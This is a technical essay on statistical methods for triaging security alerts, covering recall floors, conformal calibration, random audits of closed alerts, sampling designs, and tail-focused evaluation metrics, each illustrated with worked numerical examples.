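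Having few labels also lengthens the queue. With 59 calibration items, the threshold has to be the lowest score among them, which is usually well below where it needs to be. In the worked example with the 98% score, the filter would typically forward about 2,330 alerts a day to satisfy a 95% floor, compared with 890 if the designer knew the right threshold. With 299 items, the threshold can move up to the ninth-lowest score, and the queue shrinks to about 1,360 alerts a day. The extra 240 labels would save roughly 160 hours of review a day.

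### Overall coverage is not recall

Conformal risk control grew out of conformal prediction, whose standard guarantee is easy to mistake for a recall floor. For each alert, conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels, which may be "benign", "genuine" or both. A triage system can close the alerts whose set contains only "benign" and forward the rest. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true label for at least 1 − a of all alerts, a property known as coverage. Setting a to 5% does not guarantee 95% recall, because coverage is averaged over all alerts, and nearly all of them are benign.

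Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, derive how little this guarantees for genuine items. Let π be the prevalence, C_g the coverage among genuine items and C_b the coverage among benign ones. Overall coverage is the weighted average of the two, so

1 − a ≤ π × C_g + (1 − π) × C_b

Since C_b is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most π × C_g + 1 − π. Rearranging gives

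C_g ≥ max(0, 1 − a/π)

In the worked example, π is 0.1%. With a at 5%, a/π is 50 and the guaranteed coverage of genuine alerts is zero. The method may be wrong about 500 alerts a day, and only 10 alerts a day are genuine, so it could be wrong about every genuine one. To guarantee 95% coverage of genuine alerts, the designer would have to require overall coverage of 99.995%.

The gap appears in real data even when genuine items are much more common. Li and colleagues studied lung cancer patients, of whom 22.8% died within two years. At 90% overall coverage, the formula guarantees only 56% coverage of those who died. One version of the system cut the share of patients sent for human review from 100% to 42.5% while overall coverage stayed at 91%, but it cleared without review 39% of the patients who later died. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found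 that in skin images, coverage of melanoma fell short of the target, while overall coverage met it because coverage of ordinary moles was above it.

The remedy is to calibrate on genuine items alone, as both floor methods above do. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) shows the effect on drug compounds, 8% of which had failed clinical trials because they were toxic. With one threshold for all compounds and a 90% target, coverage of the toxic compounds was 4.2%. A separate threshold for each class raised it to 94.6%, but the average set grew from 0.99 labels to 1.75, so roughly three-quarters of the compounds would need a laboratory test. In the lung cancer data, separate thresholds reduced wrongly cleared deaths to 1.7% by sending 96% of patients to review. The calibration sets contained about seven deaths on average, and the method needs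 at least nine before it can clear anyone.

### How a system can meet the floor and still lose genuine items

Suppose ten genuine items arrive, nine of them routine and one a rare warning of something far worse. A filter that forwards the nine and closes the warning has 90% recall, so it meets a 90% floor even if it does this every day. In general, a floor of 1 − α allows a system to close every item of a given kind, provided that kind makes up no more than α of the genuine items.

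Minimizing workload makes this outcome likely, because the queue is shortest when the permitted misses are the items that take the most reviews to find. In the earlier example, the two new attacks sat among 2,000 similar-looking alerts, and closing that group saves 333 hours a day. A designer who minimizes workload under an 80% recall floor would close it.

The most direct solution is to set a separate recall floor for each kind of item. Tian and Feng work out the mathematics and warn that, with more than two categories, there may be no classifier that satisfies all the limits at once. In triage, reviewing everything satisfies every floor, but a center with a fixed review budget may still be unable to meet its floors. Each kind of item also needs its own calibration set. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) argues that no distribution-free method can give a guarantee for a kind with no recorded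 examples, and adds that labelled data tend to under-represent the rare classes people care about.

A looser answer is to weight each miss by severity, which conformal risk control allows. Suppose missing a rare warning has a loss of 1 and missing a routine item has a loss of 0.1. Closing one rare warning in every ten genuine items then gives an average loss of 0.1, which exceeds a limit of 0.02. This needs only 49 calibration items in total, but somebody has to grade the severity of each one, and the rare-warning weight has no effect if the set contains no rare warnings.

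Measured recall also includes only the genuine items that somebody has identified. At eight confirmed attacks a day, a center collects 59 in just over a week and can correctly report at least 95% recall for familiar attacks with 95% confidence. If two new attacks also arrive each day and the filter closes both, true recall may be as low as 76%, and the center could discover this only by checking the suppressed pool. Careless investigation raises measured recall further, because an attack that an analyst wrongly marks as benign no longer counts as a miss.

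Wrong labels can push the threshold in either direction. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies random errors, in which some of the items labelled genuine are benign. Those items have low scores, so they lower the threshold. The floor still holds, but the queue grows. In one of the paper's examples, 15% of the priority labels are wrong, and the threshold that appears to give a 5% miss rate actually gives about 0.6%. The same error rate in the worked example, with the 98% score, would raise the queue from 890 alerts a day to about 6,700. Their method can correct the threshold if experts supply a figure that is sure not to overstate the share of wrong labels. Unbiased estimates of that share let the miss rate exceed its limit too often.

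Their reassuring result depends on the errors being random within each class. Analysts are probably more likely to misjudge an attack that looks harmless. If they record such attacks as benign, the attacks labeled as such in the calibration set are mostly the obvious ones. The threshold then ends up too high, and true recall can fall below the floor.

The guarantee no longer holds when distribution shift changes what genuine items look like, as a new kind of attack can. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect the guarantee, because calibration uses only genuine items, and a change in benign traffic affects the queue but not recall. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) calibrated a web-attack detector to close at most 5% of attacks, but the detector closed 65% of one attack family that was missing from its training and calibration data.

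Two methods partly address changes in the data. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their guarantee to shifted data by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new ones. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that reuses older data when both genuine and benign items have changed, and that adapts when the older data are uninformative. Neither method can supply examples of an attack that nobody has recorded.

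Shift is hardest to manage for the rarest warnings. A warning that occurs once a month takes almost five years to produce 59 examples, and by then the equipment and people involved in the oldest ones may have changed. Keeping only the past year's examples leaves 12, which support a floor of 78%.

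## What theory says about random review of suppressed items

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a center cannot find out how many genuine alerts its filter closes without opening some of the closed ones. Suppose an auditor has a method that turns the labels of reviewed alerts into an upper limit on the number of misses, and that the limit holds at least 95% of the time, whatever the truth is. Suppose also that two centers receive the same alerts, run the same filter and get the same labels for everything their analysts review, but every closed alert is benign at the first center and an attack at the second. The auditor has identical data from both, so the method must treat them identically. To hold 95% of the time at the second center, the limit has to cover the whole suppressed pool at least 95% of the time. The auditor therefore has to report a limit of 9,500 misses a day at the first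 center too, which is just the size of the pool and gives no information about how many closed alerts are genuine.

The second center, where all 9,500 closed alerts are attacks, is implausible. The filter's own probabilities would suggest a handful, but they rest on selective labels, so relying on them means assuming that closed alerts behave like reviewed ones with similar features. The two new attacks a day in the worked example violate that assumption. An auditor can still make an estimate by assuming something about the closed alerts, but a guarantee without such an assumption requires opening them.

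### How many closed alerts somebody has to open

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out the minimum number. Let N be the number of closed alerts, and suppose the auditor wants to rule out m or more misses among them. The auditor accepts a risk δ of passing a pool that has m misses and a risk β of failing a clean one. On a clean pool, the auditor then has to open at least

(1 − β − δ) × N/m

alerts on average. To see why, take a clean pool in which the auditor would open T alerts, and hide m attacks in it at random. The chance that any hidden attack is among those T alerts is at most mT/N. If none is, the auditor gets the same results as before and passes the pool. The chance of wrongly passing it is therefore at least 1 − β − mT/N, and this mustn't exceed δ.

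For one day's pool of 9,500 alerts, with m at 2 and both risks at 5%, the minimum is 4,275 reviews. Plain random sampling takes 7,376 reviews, or about 1,229 hours of work, and none of them can turn up a miss. The center can review only 500 alerts a day, so it has to spread the audit over many days and settle for a conclusion about the average miss rate. Spreading it out doesn't make the task easier, because two misses a day is still one in every 4,750 closed alerts.

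The limit from a clean sample comes from the same calculation as the 59-item calibration set. If a share p of the closed alerts are genuine, the chance that n random reviews all turn out benign is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 complication-free operations can say only that the risk is probably below 3%.

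The table applies the exact formula to the worked example, with 50 random reviews a day. The last column assumes that analysts confirm eight attacks a day among the alerts they do see.

| Clean reviews in a row | Days needed | Misses a day still possible | Recall guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 552 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 19 | 30% |
| 4,500 | 90 | 6.3 | 56% |
| 14,250 | 285 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 67,600 | 1,352 | 0.42 | 95% |

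If the filter loses two attacks a day, each review has a 2 in 9,500 chance of finding one, so 50 reviews a day find one about every 95 days. A clean month, with no finds, is then 73% likely, so the center can conclude very little from one. Showing that the rate is below two a day takes about 14,200 clean reviews, or 285 days and roughly 2,370 hours. If even one review finds an attack, that number is no longer enough. An audit planned to allow for one find needs about 22,500 reviews, or 451 days. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the genuine alerts they open, every limit in the third column rises by a quarter.

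As with overall coverage, the choice of denominator greatly affects how a center's results look. After the clean month, the center could truthfully report with 95% confidence that at least 99.8% of its closures were correct, but the same evidence would only support a claim that recall was at least 30%.

Random review is also a poor way to catch individual attacks, so it has to be justified by what the center learns from it. With the 98% score from the earlier tables, moving 50 of the 500 daily reviews from the top of the queue to random checks lowers recall from about 91% to 90%. That is one extra missed attack every 12 days, while the random checks catch at most one every 95 days.

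### Apple tasting

Random review provides more than an estimate of a rate, because once it turns up a new kind of attack, a retrained filter may catch the next one. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, introduced a model of learning in which the learner gets labels only for the items it reviews. In the version that Grant and Leslie (2021) describe in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, a worker in a packing plant looks at apples one by one and tries to pick out the bad ones. Tasting an apple reveals whether it is bad but makes it unsellable. An untasted apple goes to market, and the worker never finds out whether it was bad. In triage, reviewing an alert corresponds to tasting an apple, and the learner's mistakes are needless reviews and misses.

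Helmbold and colleagues' solution takes an ordinary learning algorithm, designed for a world in which every label arrives, and adds random reviews. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, state the result. If the ordinary algorithm makes at most M₊ needless reviews and M₋ misses, the randomized version makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes on average over T alerts. The square root comes from a simple trade-off. Whenever the ordinary algorithm would close an alert, the randomized one reviews it anyway with probability q. This adds at most qT needless reviews. The ordinary algorithm improves only when it gets the label of an attack it would have closed, and on average about 1/q such attacks arrive before a check catches one. That makes at most M₋/q misses. The sum qT + M₋/q is smallest at q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

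The worked example's filter closes about 3.5 million alerts a year. Suppose it needs labels from ten missed attacks to learn everything it has to. The formula then gives a review rate of 0.17% of the closed alerts, about 16 a day, and allows up to 5,900 misses a year. That result looks terrible because the formula gives a miss the same weight as a needless review. If a miss counts r times as much, the best q becomes √(r × M₋/T). At a ratio of 100 to 1, this is 161 random checks a day. Fifty a day is the best choice only at a ratio of about 10 to 1, which is far lower than most security managers would probably accept. The formula assumes the worst case, in which missed attacks keep arriving in large numbers, so a center with few attacks could reasonably check less.

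How fast a learner can improve depends on which kind of item is rare. Raman and colleagues compare two simple situations. In the harder one, which is much closer to triage, a single unknown pattern is genuine and everything else is benign, and the expected number of mistakes grows with √T. In the other, a single unknown pattern is benign and everything else is genuine, so the learner can review everything and know the answer after one mistake.

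Until recently, every known method for this problem relied on randomness, except in some trivial cases. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that a deterministic learner can succeed whenever a randomized one can, provided that some rule in the learner's repertoire labels every item correctly. The deterministic learner makes at most about √(log T) times as many mistakes. The single-pattern case suggests how this is possible. The learner closes the first √T alerts that show a given pattern and reviews the next one. If the pattern is genuine, the learner misses it √T times before catching it. Reviewing a benign pattern is needless, but each such review uses up more than √T of the T alerts, so there can be at most √T of them.

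For a year's closed alerts, √T is about 1,860. That may be acceptable as a yearly total, but an attacker who knows the rule can succeed with any new pattern that many times before anyone looks. Random checks give every attempt the same small chance of discovery, which is a good reason to keep them even though the theory no longer requires them.

Choosing the order of review doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner decide which item to judge next, as a center could if it held a whole day's alerts. This makes some problems easier, but with a single hidden pattern the number of mistakes still grows roughly with the square root of the number of items.

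Grant and Leslie study a version with unequal costs, with credit card fraud as one example. Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability for every possible fraud model. For each transaction, it draws one model at random by those probabilities and investigates if doing so would cost less under that model. They prove that the extra cost, compared with somebody who knows the true model, grows no faster than √(d × T × log T), where d is the number of features. But that person would still follow a cost rule and accept all the misses it allows. Their setup also assumes that the true model never changes. As the method grows certain, it mostly stops investigating transactions that look harmless, so it has little chance of noticing a kind of fraud that first appears in the second year.

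### Sampling by score or severity

Under uniform sampling, most reviews go to alerts that almost nobody would suspect, so a center might sample the suspicious ones more heavily. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 closed alerts scored just below the threshold, and the center takes 40 of its 50 daily checks from those and 10 from the other 9,000.

The raw share of attacks in this sample would be misleading because some alerts are more likely to be selected than others. The standard correction divides each attack found by its alert's probability of selection. An alert near the threshold has an 8% chance of selection, so an attack found there counts as 12.5 misses. A low-scoring alert has a 1 in 900 chance, so an attack found there counts as 900. This removes the bias because each missed attack adds one to the estimate on average, whether it has an 8% chance of adding 12.5 or a 1 in 900 chance of adding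 900.

It doesn't remove the noise. The table again assumes two misses a day. The error columns give the standard deviation, in misses a day, of an estimate based on a year of checks.

| Where the two misses are | Days between finds, uniform | Days between finds, weighted | Error, uniform | Error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near the threshold | 95 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| One in each group | 95 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
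| Both low-scoring | 95 | 450 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

In the middle row, weighted sampling finds attacks eight times as often, yet its estimate is worse because it depends almost entirely on whether a rare 900-point find turns up. In the bottom row, which matches the new attacks that the filter scores low, weighted sampling finds attacks less often and its estimate is also worse.

Weighting also weakens a clean result. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula that computes a limit for each group separately and adds the limits. After 285 clean days, the weighted design can only rule out more than 11.8 misses a day, compared with 2.0 for uniform draws, because it has opened few low-scoring alerts. A better ordering cannot fix this completely, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's minimum of about N/m reviews applies to every auditor who wants a guarantee without assumptions, including one who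 uses the filter's scores and changes plans after each review.

Weighting by severity makes more sense when the question is about severity. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. One of their designs draws transactions with probability proportional to their value. Another weights each transaction by its value multiplied by an AI system's prediction of how badly the company misstated it. If the predictions were perfect, every draw would contribute the same amount and the estimate would have no sampling noise.

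Bad predictions can badly distort the estimate in that second design. Suppose a completely false transaction is worth 1% of the company's total, and the AI system rates it as so reliable that its chance of selection on a given draw is 0.001%. If the auditor draws it, it enters the average with a value of 1,000, although the true answer lies between 0 and 1. Shekhar and colleagues therefore propose a safer method, which chooses the sampling probabilities without the predictions and uses the predictions afterwards to reduce noise. The method uses the audit results to decide how much weight to give the predictions, and gives them none if they turn out to be useless.

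A center could also divide its checks. If it draws 25 of the 50 uniformly at random and the rest by score or severity, every closed alert has at least a 1 in 380 chance of selection, and no find counts as more than 380 misses. The center can't give any alert a zero chance, because each find is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, and no weight can make up for a group that nobody samples.

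### Which insurance claims to investigate

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, describe insurers' usual practice as investigating the claims a model rates most likely to be fraudulent. They propose drawing claims at random instead, with probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. Suspicious claims are still more likely to be investigated, but any claim can be selected.

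A simulation compared the usual strategy with proportional selection. Each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and the true model gave both features a weight of 1. In each of 50 runs, the simulated insurer started with guesses of 2 and 1 for the weights and investigated 1,000 claims. The usual strategy always selected claims with both features at their maximum. Those claims reveal only the sum of the two weights, since weights of 1.5 and 0.5 predict the same outcomes for them as 1 and 1. The estimates therefore settled on wrong values, however many claims the insurer investigated. Proportional selection chose varied claims, and its estimates converged on the true weights.

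This simulation clearly illustrates how selective labels can trap a model that keeps learning, but it is limited evidence about triage. Revelas and colleagues conjecture a condition under which a strategy eventually converges on the truth, but they haven't proved it. Every claim in the simulation also had at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent, so even the least suspicious ones were checked fairly often. Where genuine items are rare, proportional selection can neglect the important ones. If the model gives one alert a 1% chance of being genuine and another 0.01%, the second is checked a hundred times less often, and a new kind of attack may well get the lower score.

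Revelas and colleagues also compared proportional selection with Thompson sampling in a simulation that included claims with fraud probabilities as low as 0.25%. Thompson sampling divided the claims into 50 groups and estimated a separate fraud rate for each. It quickly identified the high-fraud groups but did poorly on the low-fraud groups because it rarely investigated them. Proportional selection did better throughout. However, its model had only one unknown number to estimate and already had the correct mathematical form, which an insurer wouldn't normally know.

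### How a center can pass the audit and still lose attacks

These guarantees don't cover alerts removed before the auditor draws a sample. Suppose a database rule discards 3,000 alerts a day without recording them, including both new attacks. The auditor samples from the remaining 6,500 closed alerts and finds no attacks. After 285 days, the auditor reports with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1.4 attacks a day, even though the center is still missing two.

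Merging can do the same. If software combines 40 related alerts into one entry and the reviewer opens only the first, the other 39 have no chance of selection. The center can avoid both problems by choosing the sample when alerts arrive, before any rule or filter acts on them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that sampling from all items, instead of only the suppressed ones, multiplies the number of labels needed by about one divided by the suppressed share of the total. If 95% of alerts are suppressed, the center needs only about 5% more labels.

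The draws also have to be unpredictable. If the center always checks the first 50 alerts it closes each morning, an attacker who learns this can wait until the afternoon. A manager who wants a good audit result could arrange for doubtful alerts to close later in the day. Even random draws fail if the filter has access to them, because a filter that forwards exactly the alerts chosen for checking would pass every audit. The center should keep the selection secret until the filter has made its decision.

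Reusing labels is a subtler problem that well-meaning developers are likely to run into. If a filter loses two attacks a day, 14,250 random checks will find three of them on average. The developers write three rules that catch those three attacks and run the new filter on the old sample. It now has no misses there, which they could present as 14,250 clean reviews. But if the three attacks had little in common with the hundreds that nobody checked, the new filter still loses nearly two a day. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prohibit this reuse and point out that even knowing whether the earlier filter passed can influence the design of the next one. The old labels can be used for training, but judging the new filter takes a fresh sample and, in this example, another 285 days. A center that instead splits its daily checks evenly between training and judging would need 570 days for each verdict.

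Choosing among several filters also requires more reviews. To certify ten versions at once, each at the same limit, the center needs about 25,200 clean reviews per version instead of 14,200, though several versions can share a sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a procedure that needs fewer reviews when the filters differ only in how many items they close. The center fixes its target in advance, tests the most cautious filter first, moves on to more aggressive ones and stops at the first failure. It can wrongly certify a filter only if the first one that exceeds the target passes its test, so the overall risk stays at 5% without extra reviews.

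A center can also go wrong by deciding during the audit when to stop. Suppose it plans 14,200 reviews, finds one attack, and extends the audit to 22,500 reviews, which would have been enough if it had planned from the start to allow one attack. With a true rate of two misses a day, this extension raises the chance of wrongly passing from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more.

Shekhar and colleagues' method lets the auditor stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and tests a claimed miss rate by betting on the outcome of each review, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches $20. An auditor who bets everything on clean results would reject a rate of two misses a day after about 14,200 clean reviews, the same number as before,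 but would lose the whole stake on finding a single miss. With smaller bets, the auditor keeps some of the stake after finding a miss but takes longer to reject the claim.

Finally, an average over 285 days can be low even if the current rate is high. Suppose the filter missed nothing for 250 days and then began missing two attacks a day from a new campaign. After 35 more days, there is still a 69% chance that the random checks have found none of them, and the average for the whole period is only 0.25 a day. Shekhar and colleagues also note that an AI system's accuracy on a new period's records is unknown, even if it has done well before. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1991) studies learning when the right answer gradually changes, and measures algorithms by how much change they can tolerate between examples. At 50 checks a day, with one find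 every 95 days, a triage filter gets very few examples of its misses, so it can probably tolerate very little change.

A clean record applies only to the version of the filter that was checked, so changing the filter has the same effect as a change in the attacks. If the center retrains every month, each version gets only 1,500 checks, which can't rule out 19 misses a day. Showing that each month's version misses fewer than two a day would take about 475 random checks a day, nearly the entire review budget.

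## What theory says about tail-focused metrics

The case for tail-focused metrics is that the usual scores can look excellent while attacks disappear.

Negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that are benign. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports it, alongside recall, as a sign of how reliable an agent's closures are. In the worked example, closing all 10,000 alerts gives a negative predictive value of 99.9% and a recall of zero. Closing half of them at random also gives 99.9%, and the filter that misses two attacks a day reaches 99.98%. Attacks are so rare here that a filter would score badly only if it closed them selectively, and accuracy is similarly insensitive to missed attacks.

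F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is zero for a filter that closes every alert, but it counts a needless review as heavily as a miss. The cautious filter, which finds all 10 attacks in 500 reviews, has an F1 of 0.04. A filter that forwards four alerts, two of them attacks, scores 0.29 even though it misses the other eight attacks. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found that the threshold with the best F1 also changes with prevalence. For a model of moderate quality, that threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 across prevalences between 1% and one in a million.

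*SIR-Bench* uses a version of F1 that weights recall more heavily and replaces precision with the share of benign alerts the agent correctly dismisses. It estimates that experienced human analysts would score about 0.86, based on 85–90% of attacks detected and 70–80% of benign alerts dismissed. In the worked example, dismissing 75% of the benign alerts would leave about 2,500 needless reviews a day, five times the budget. If the formula used actual precision, the same performance would score about 0.03.

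The quality figure in the earlier tables is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the share of benign alerts that analysts have to review. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) explains that AUROC makes filters look better than they are when attacks are rare, because it divides false alarms by the huge number of benign items, so thousands of false alarms barely change the score. AUROC also averages over attacks, so a filter that ranks the eight familiar attacks above everything else and places the two new ones at random has an AUROC of 90%.

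Many researchers therefore recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses it as the main ranking measure at a prevalence of about 0.1%. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that this advice is wrong as a general rule. Swapping a genuine item with a benign one ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top than near the bottom. They argue that when misses are costly, a metric should give the most credit for fixing mistakes at the bottom, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC does.

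McDermott and colleagues also simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of items were genuine, repeatedly choosing the small reordering that most improved the overall metric. Choosing by AUPRC favored the group with more genuine items and, in the more realistic version, made the ranking within the other group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved the rankings in both groups. On real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence and clearer when they didn't. A security center that selects filters by AUPRC could therefore keep getting better at detecting familiar attacks while getting worse at detecting new ones.

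### One table of alerts under ten measures

Suppose 20 alerts arrive and analysts can review eight. Five of the 20 are genuine, and the severity column gives the harm from missing each one. Filters A and B rank the alerts differently.

| Genuine alert | Severity | Rank in filter A | Rank in filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Password theft 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Password theft 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
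| Server intrusion 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Server intrusion 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

Each filter misses one attack. Filter A misses the worst one, and filter B misses a password theft.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC (as average precision) | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Recall within eight reviews | 80% | 80% |
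| Partial area, up to four false alarms | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Severity-weighted recall | 40% | 95% |
| Recall of the worst-served category | 50% | 67% |
| Average loss in the worst 10% of cases | 6 | 0.5 |

Recall within a fixed review budget is the share of all genuine items that analysts have time to open. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* uses a version of this metric, and *Ranking of Social Media Alerts with Workload Bounds in Emergency Operation Centers* (2018) trades it off against workload in data from six crises. The metric is the most practical single number for a center with a fixed staff, but it weights every attack equally.

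The partial area averages recall over only the part of the ROC curve within the center's review capacity. Here it is the average recall reached before each of the first four false alarms. Good results at workloads beyond that capacity therefore don't raise the score. *TRECVID 2020* (2021), an evaluation of video-search systems, uses an error-based version for surveillance footage and computes it separately for each activity. However, the partial area gives filter A a higher score for ranking its attacks first, which makes little difference if analysts will open all eight alerts anyway.

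Severity-weighted recall is the severity of the attacks found divided by the total severity, so filter A scores 8/20 and filter B scores 19/20. The recall of the worst-served category is the lowest recall for any kind of attack. For filter A, this is 50%, its recall on server intrusions.

### Conditional value at risk

The last row of the table is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to choose investments that minimize it. CVaR is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, and they found that it equals the smallest value, over all cutoffs η, of

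η + (average of max(loss − η, 0)) / (worst fraction)

If the loss from a miss equals its severity and all other losses are zero, filter A has one loss of 12 and 19 losses of zero. The worst 10% is two alerts, with losses of 12 and 0, so the CVaR is 6. The formula gives the same answer at η = 0. A common shortcut averages every loss at or above the cutoff, and the online notebook *stochastic risk measures* uses it as the definition of CVaR. Here the cutoff is zero, so the shortcut averages all 20 alerts and gives 0.6. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete losses, such as those from misses.

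CVaR can correct a wrong decision based on a cost ratio. When a miss counts 100 times as much as a needless review, the stricter filter from the earlier example has a total loss of 391, against 490 for the cautious filter, even though it missed an attack. CVaR instead averages the loss over the worst 1% of cases, here 100 alerts. For the cautious filter, these are 100 needless reviews, with an average loss of 1. For the stricter filter, they are one miss and 99 needless reviews, with an average loss of 1.99, so CVaR ranks the cautious filter first.

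The result depends on the fraction. Above 3.9%, the tail is large enough to contain all of the stricter filter's losses, and CVaR again ranks that filter first, as total cost does. At a small fraction such as 1%, however, reviewing all 10,000 alerts also gives an average loss of 1, so CVaR gives 9,990 needless reviews the same score as 490. A center that uses CVaR therefore also needs a workload limit.

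### Accumulated Alert Worth

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests of search technology, ran a track called Incident Streams from 2018 to 2021. Research groups built systems to pick out the disaster tweets that emergency services should see, such as requests for rescue. The track's Accumulated Alert Worth is one of the few metrics built for triage.

*I-AID* (2020), which describes one such system, gives the formula for the score, which runs from −1 to +1. Tweets that should have raised an alert determine half the score and all other tweets determine the other half, regardless of how many there are of each. A missed alert scores −1, while a correct one earns a fixed amount plus points for choosing the right categories. Wang, Nulty and Lillis (2021), in *Transformer-based Multi-task Learning for Disaster Tweet Categorisation*, explain that the penalty for false alerts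 targets consecutive ones because these would make users lose trust. The penalty grows with each false alert in a row, up to one point.

Suppose a correct alert in the worked example earns only the flat amount, which the track's code sets at 0.3. Closing everything then scores −0.5, reviewing everything about −0.35, the cautious filter about 0.13 and a perfect filter 0.15. The metric therefore ranks the four policies sensibly, but because it averages each half separately, it also has an implicit cost ratio, about 1,300 to 1 in this example. Like the default ratio based on prevalence, this ratio would roughly halve if attacks became twice as common.

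In 2019, alert worth gave a low score to a system that was highly accurate but flagged almost nothing. The run IRITrun2 had an accuracy of 96.5% on the six most important categories and a recall of 1.6%, according to TREC's score sheet. Among 9,261 tweets, it missed all nine requests for search and rescue and all 38 requests for goods or services. Its alert worth was −0.49. Another run, ICTNET2019_IS, raised so many false alerts that it scored −0.78 on the unimportant tweets, but TREC's sheet lists +0.28 on the important ones and −0.25 overall. *I-AID* scored +0.20 on the important tweets and −0.15 overall. ICTNET2019_IS had already scored higher on the important tweets, although *I-AID*'s developers called their system the first with a positive score on them.

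The September guidelines from TREC (2020) no longer list alert worth, but they do list accuracy, F1, the error in estimated priority and the quality of the top 100 tweets. In TREC's results, one 2021 run had 85% accuracy and 30% recall for search-and-rescue requests. Never assigning that category would have raised accuracy to 99.8%, because only 106 of the 55,843 tweets belonged to it.

Alerting metrics don't always penalize silence. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS* (2017) examined another TREC track, on notifications, and concluded that systems should return few tweets to rank near the top, because of how the metrics treated days with nothing relevant to report.

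### Reporting a score and training on it

A center can use a tail-focused metric to evaluate a finished filter or to train one. Evaluation requires only labelled items that were not used in training. Training on the metric is harder because a small change to a model usually leaves recall unchanged, so recall doesn't indicate how to adjust the model. Developers therefore train on a smoother loss and hope that recall improves with it.

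Worst-group training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), is the best-known way to do this. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) divides the training data into groups and trains a model to minimize the highest average loss of any group. In practice, training repeatedly puts more weight on whichever group has the highest loss at that point. In triage, the groups might be familiar attacks, new attacks and benign alerts. Benign alerts need their own group because otherwise forwarding every alert would be a perfect solution.

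A good worst-group result in training may not carry over to new data. A large neural network can memorize the twelve examples of a rare attack, bring their loss close to zero and still miss the next one. The paper shows that the gap between worst-group results in training and on new data is large in such networks unless developers apply strong regularization, which restricts the model so that it can't just memorize. Once the network has memorized the rare group, training also stops giving that group extra weight.

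CVaR training doesn't require defining groups, because it concentrates on whichever items have the highest losses. These may be rare attacks, but also benign alerts that an analyst mislabelled as attacks. Much of the training would then go toward fitting the labelling errors.

Choosing among finished filters is also a mild form of training. Suppose a category has ten examples and 20 versions of a filter each have a true recall of 80% on that category. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one version catches all ten. A developer who keeps that version and reports 100% recall is overstating its true recall, which is still 80%.

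### What protecting the tail costs

Each category needs its own genuine examples. Supporting a 95% recall floor takes 59 examples per category, so ten categories need 590. With fewer, the lowest measured recall is mostly noise. If a filter catches 90% of every kind of attack and the center has ten examples of each of ten kinds, there is a 52% chance that the lowest measured recall is 70% or less. The center might then spend months repairing a category that was no worse than the rest.

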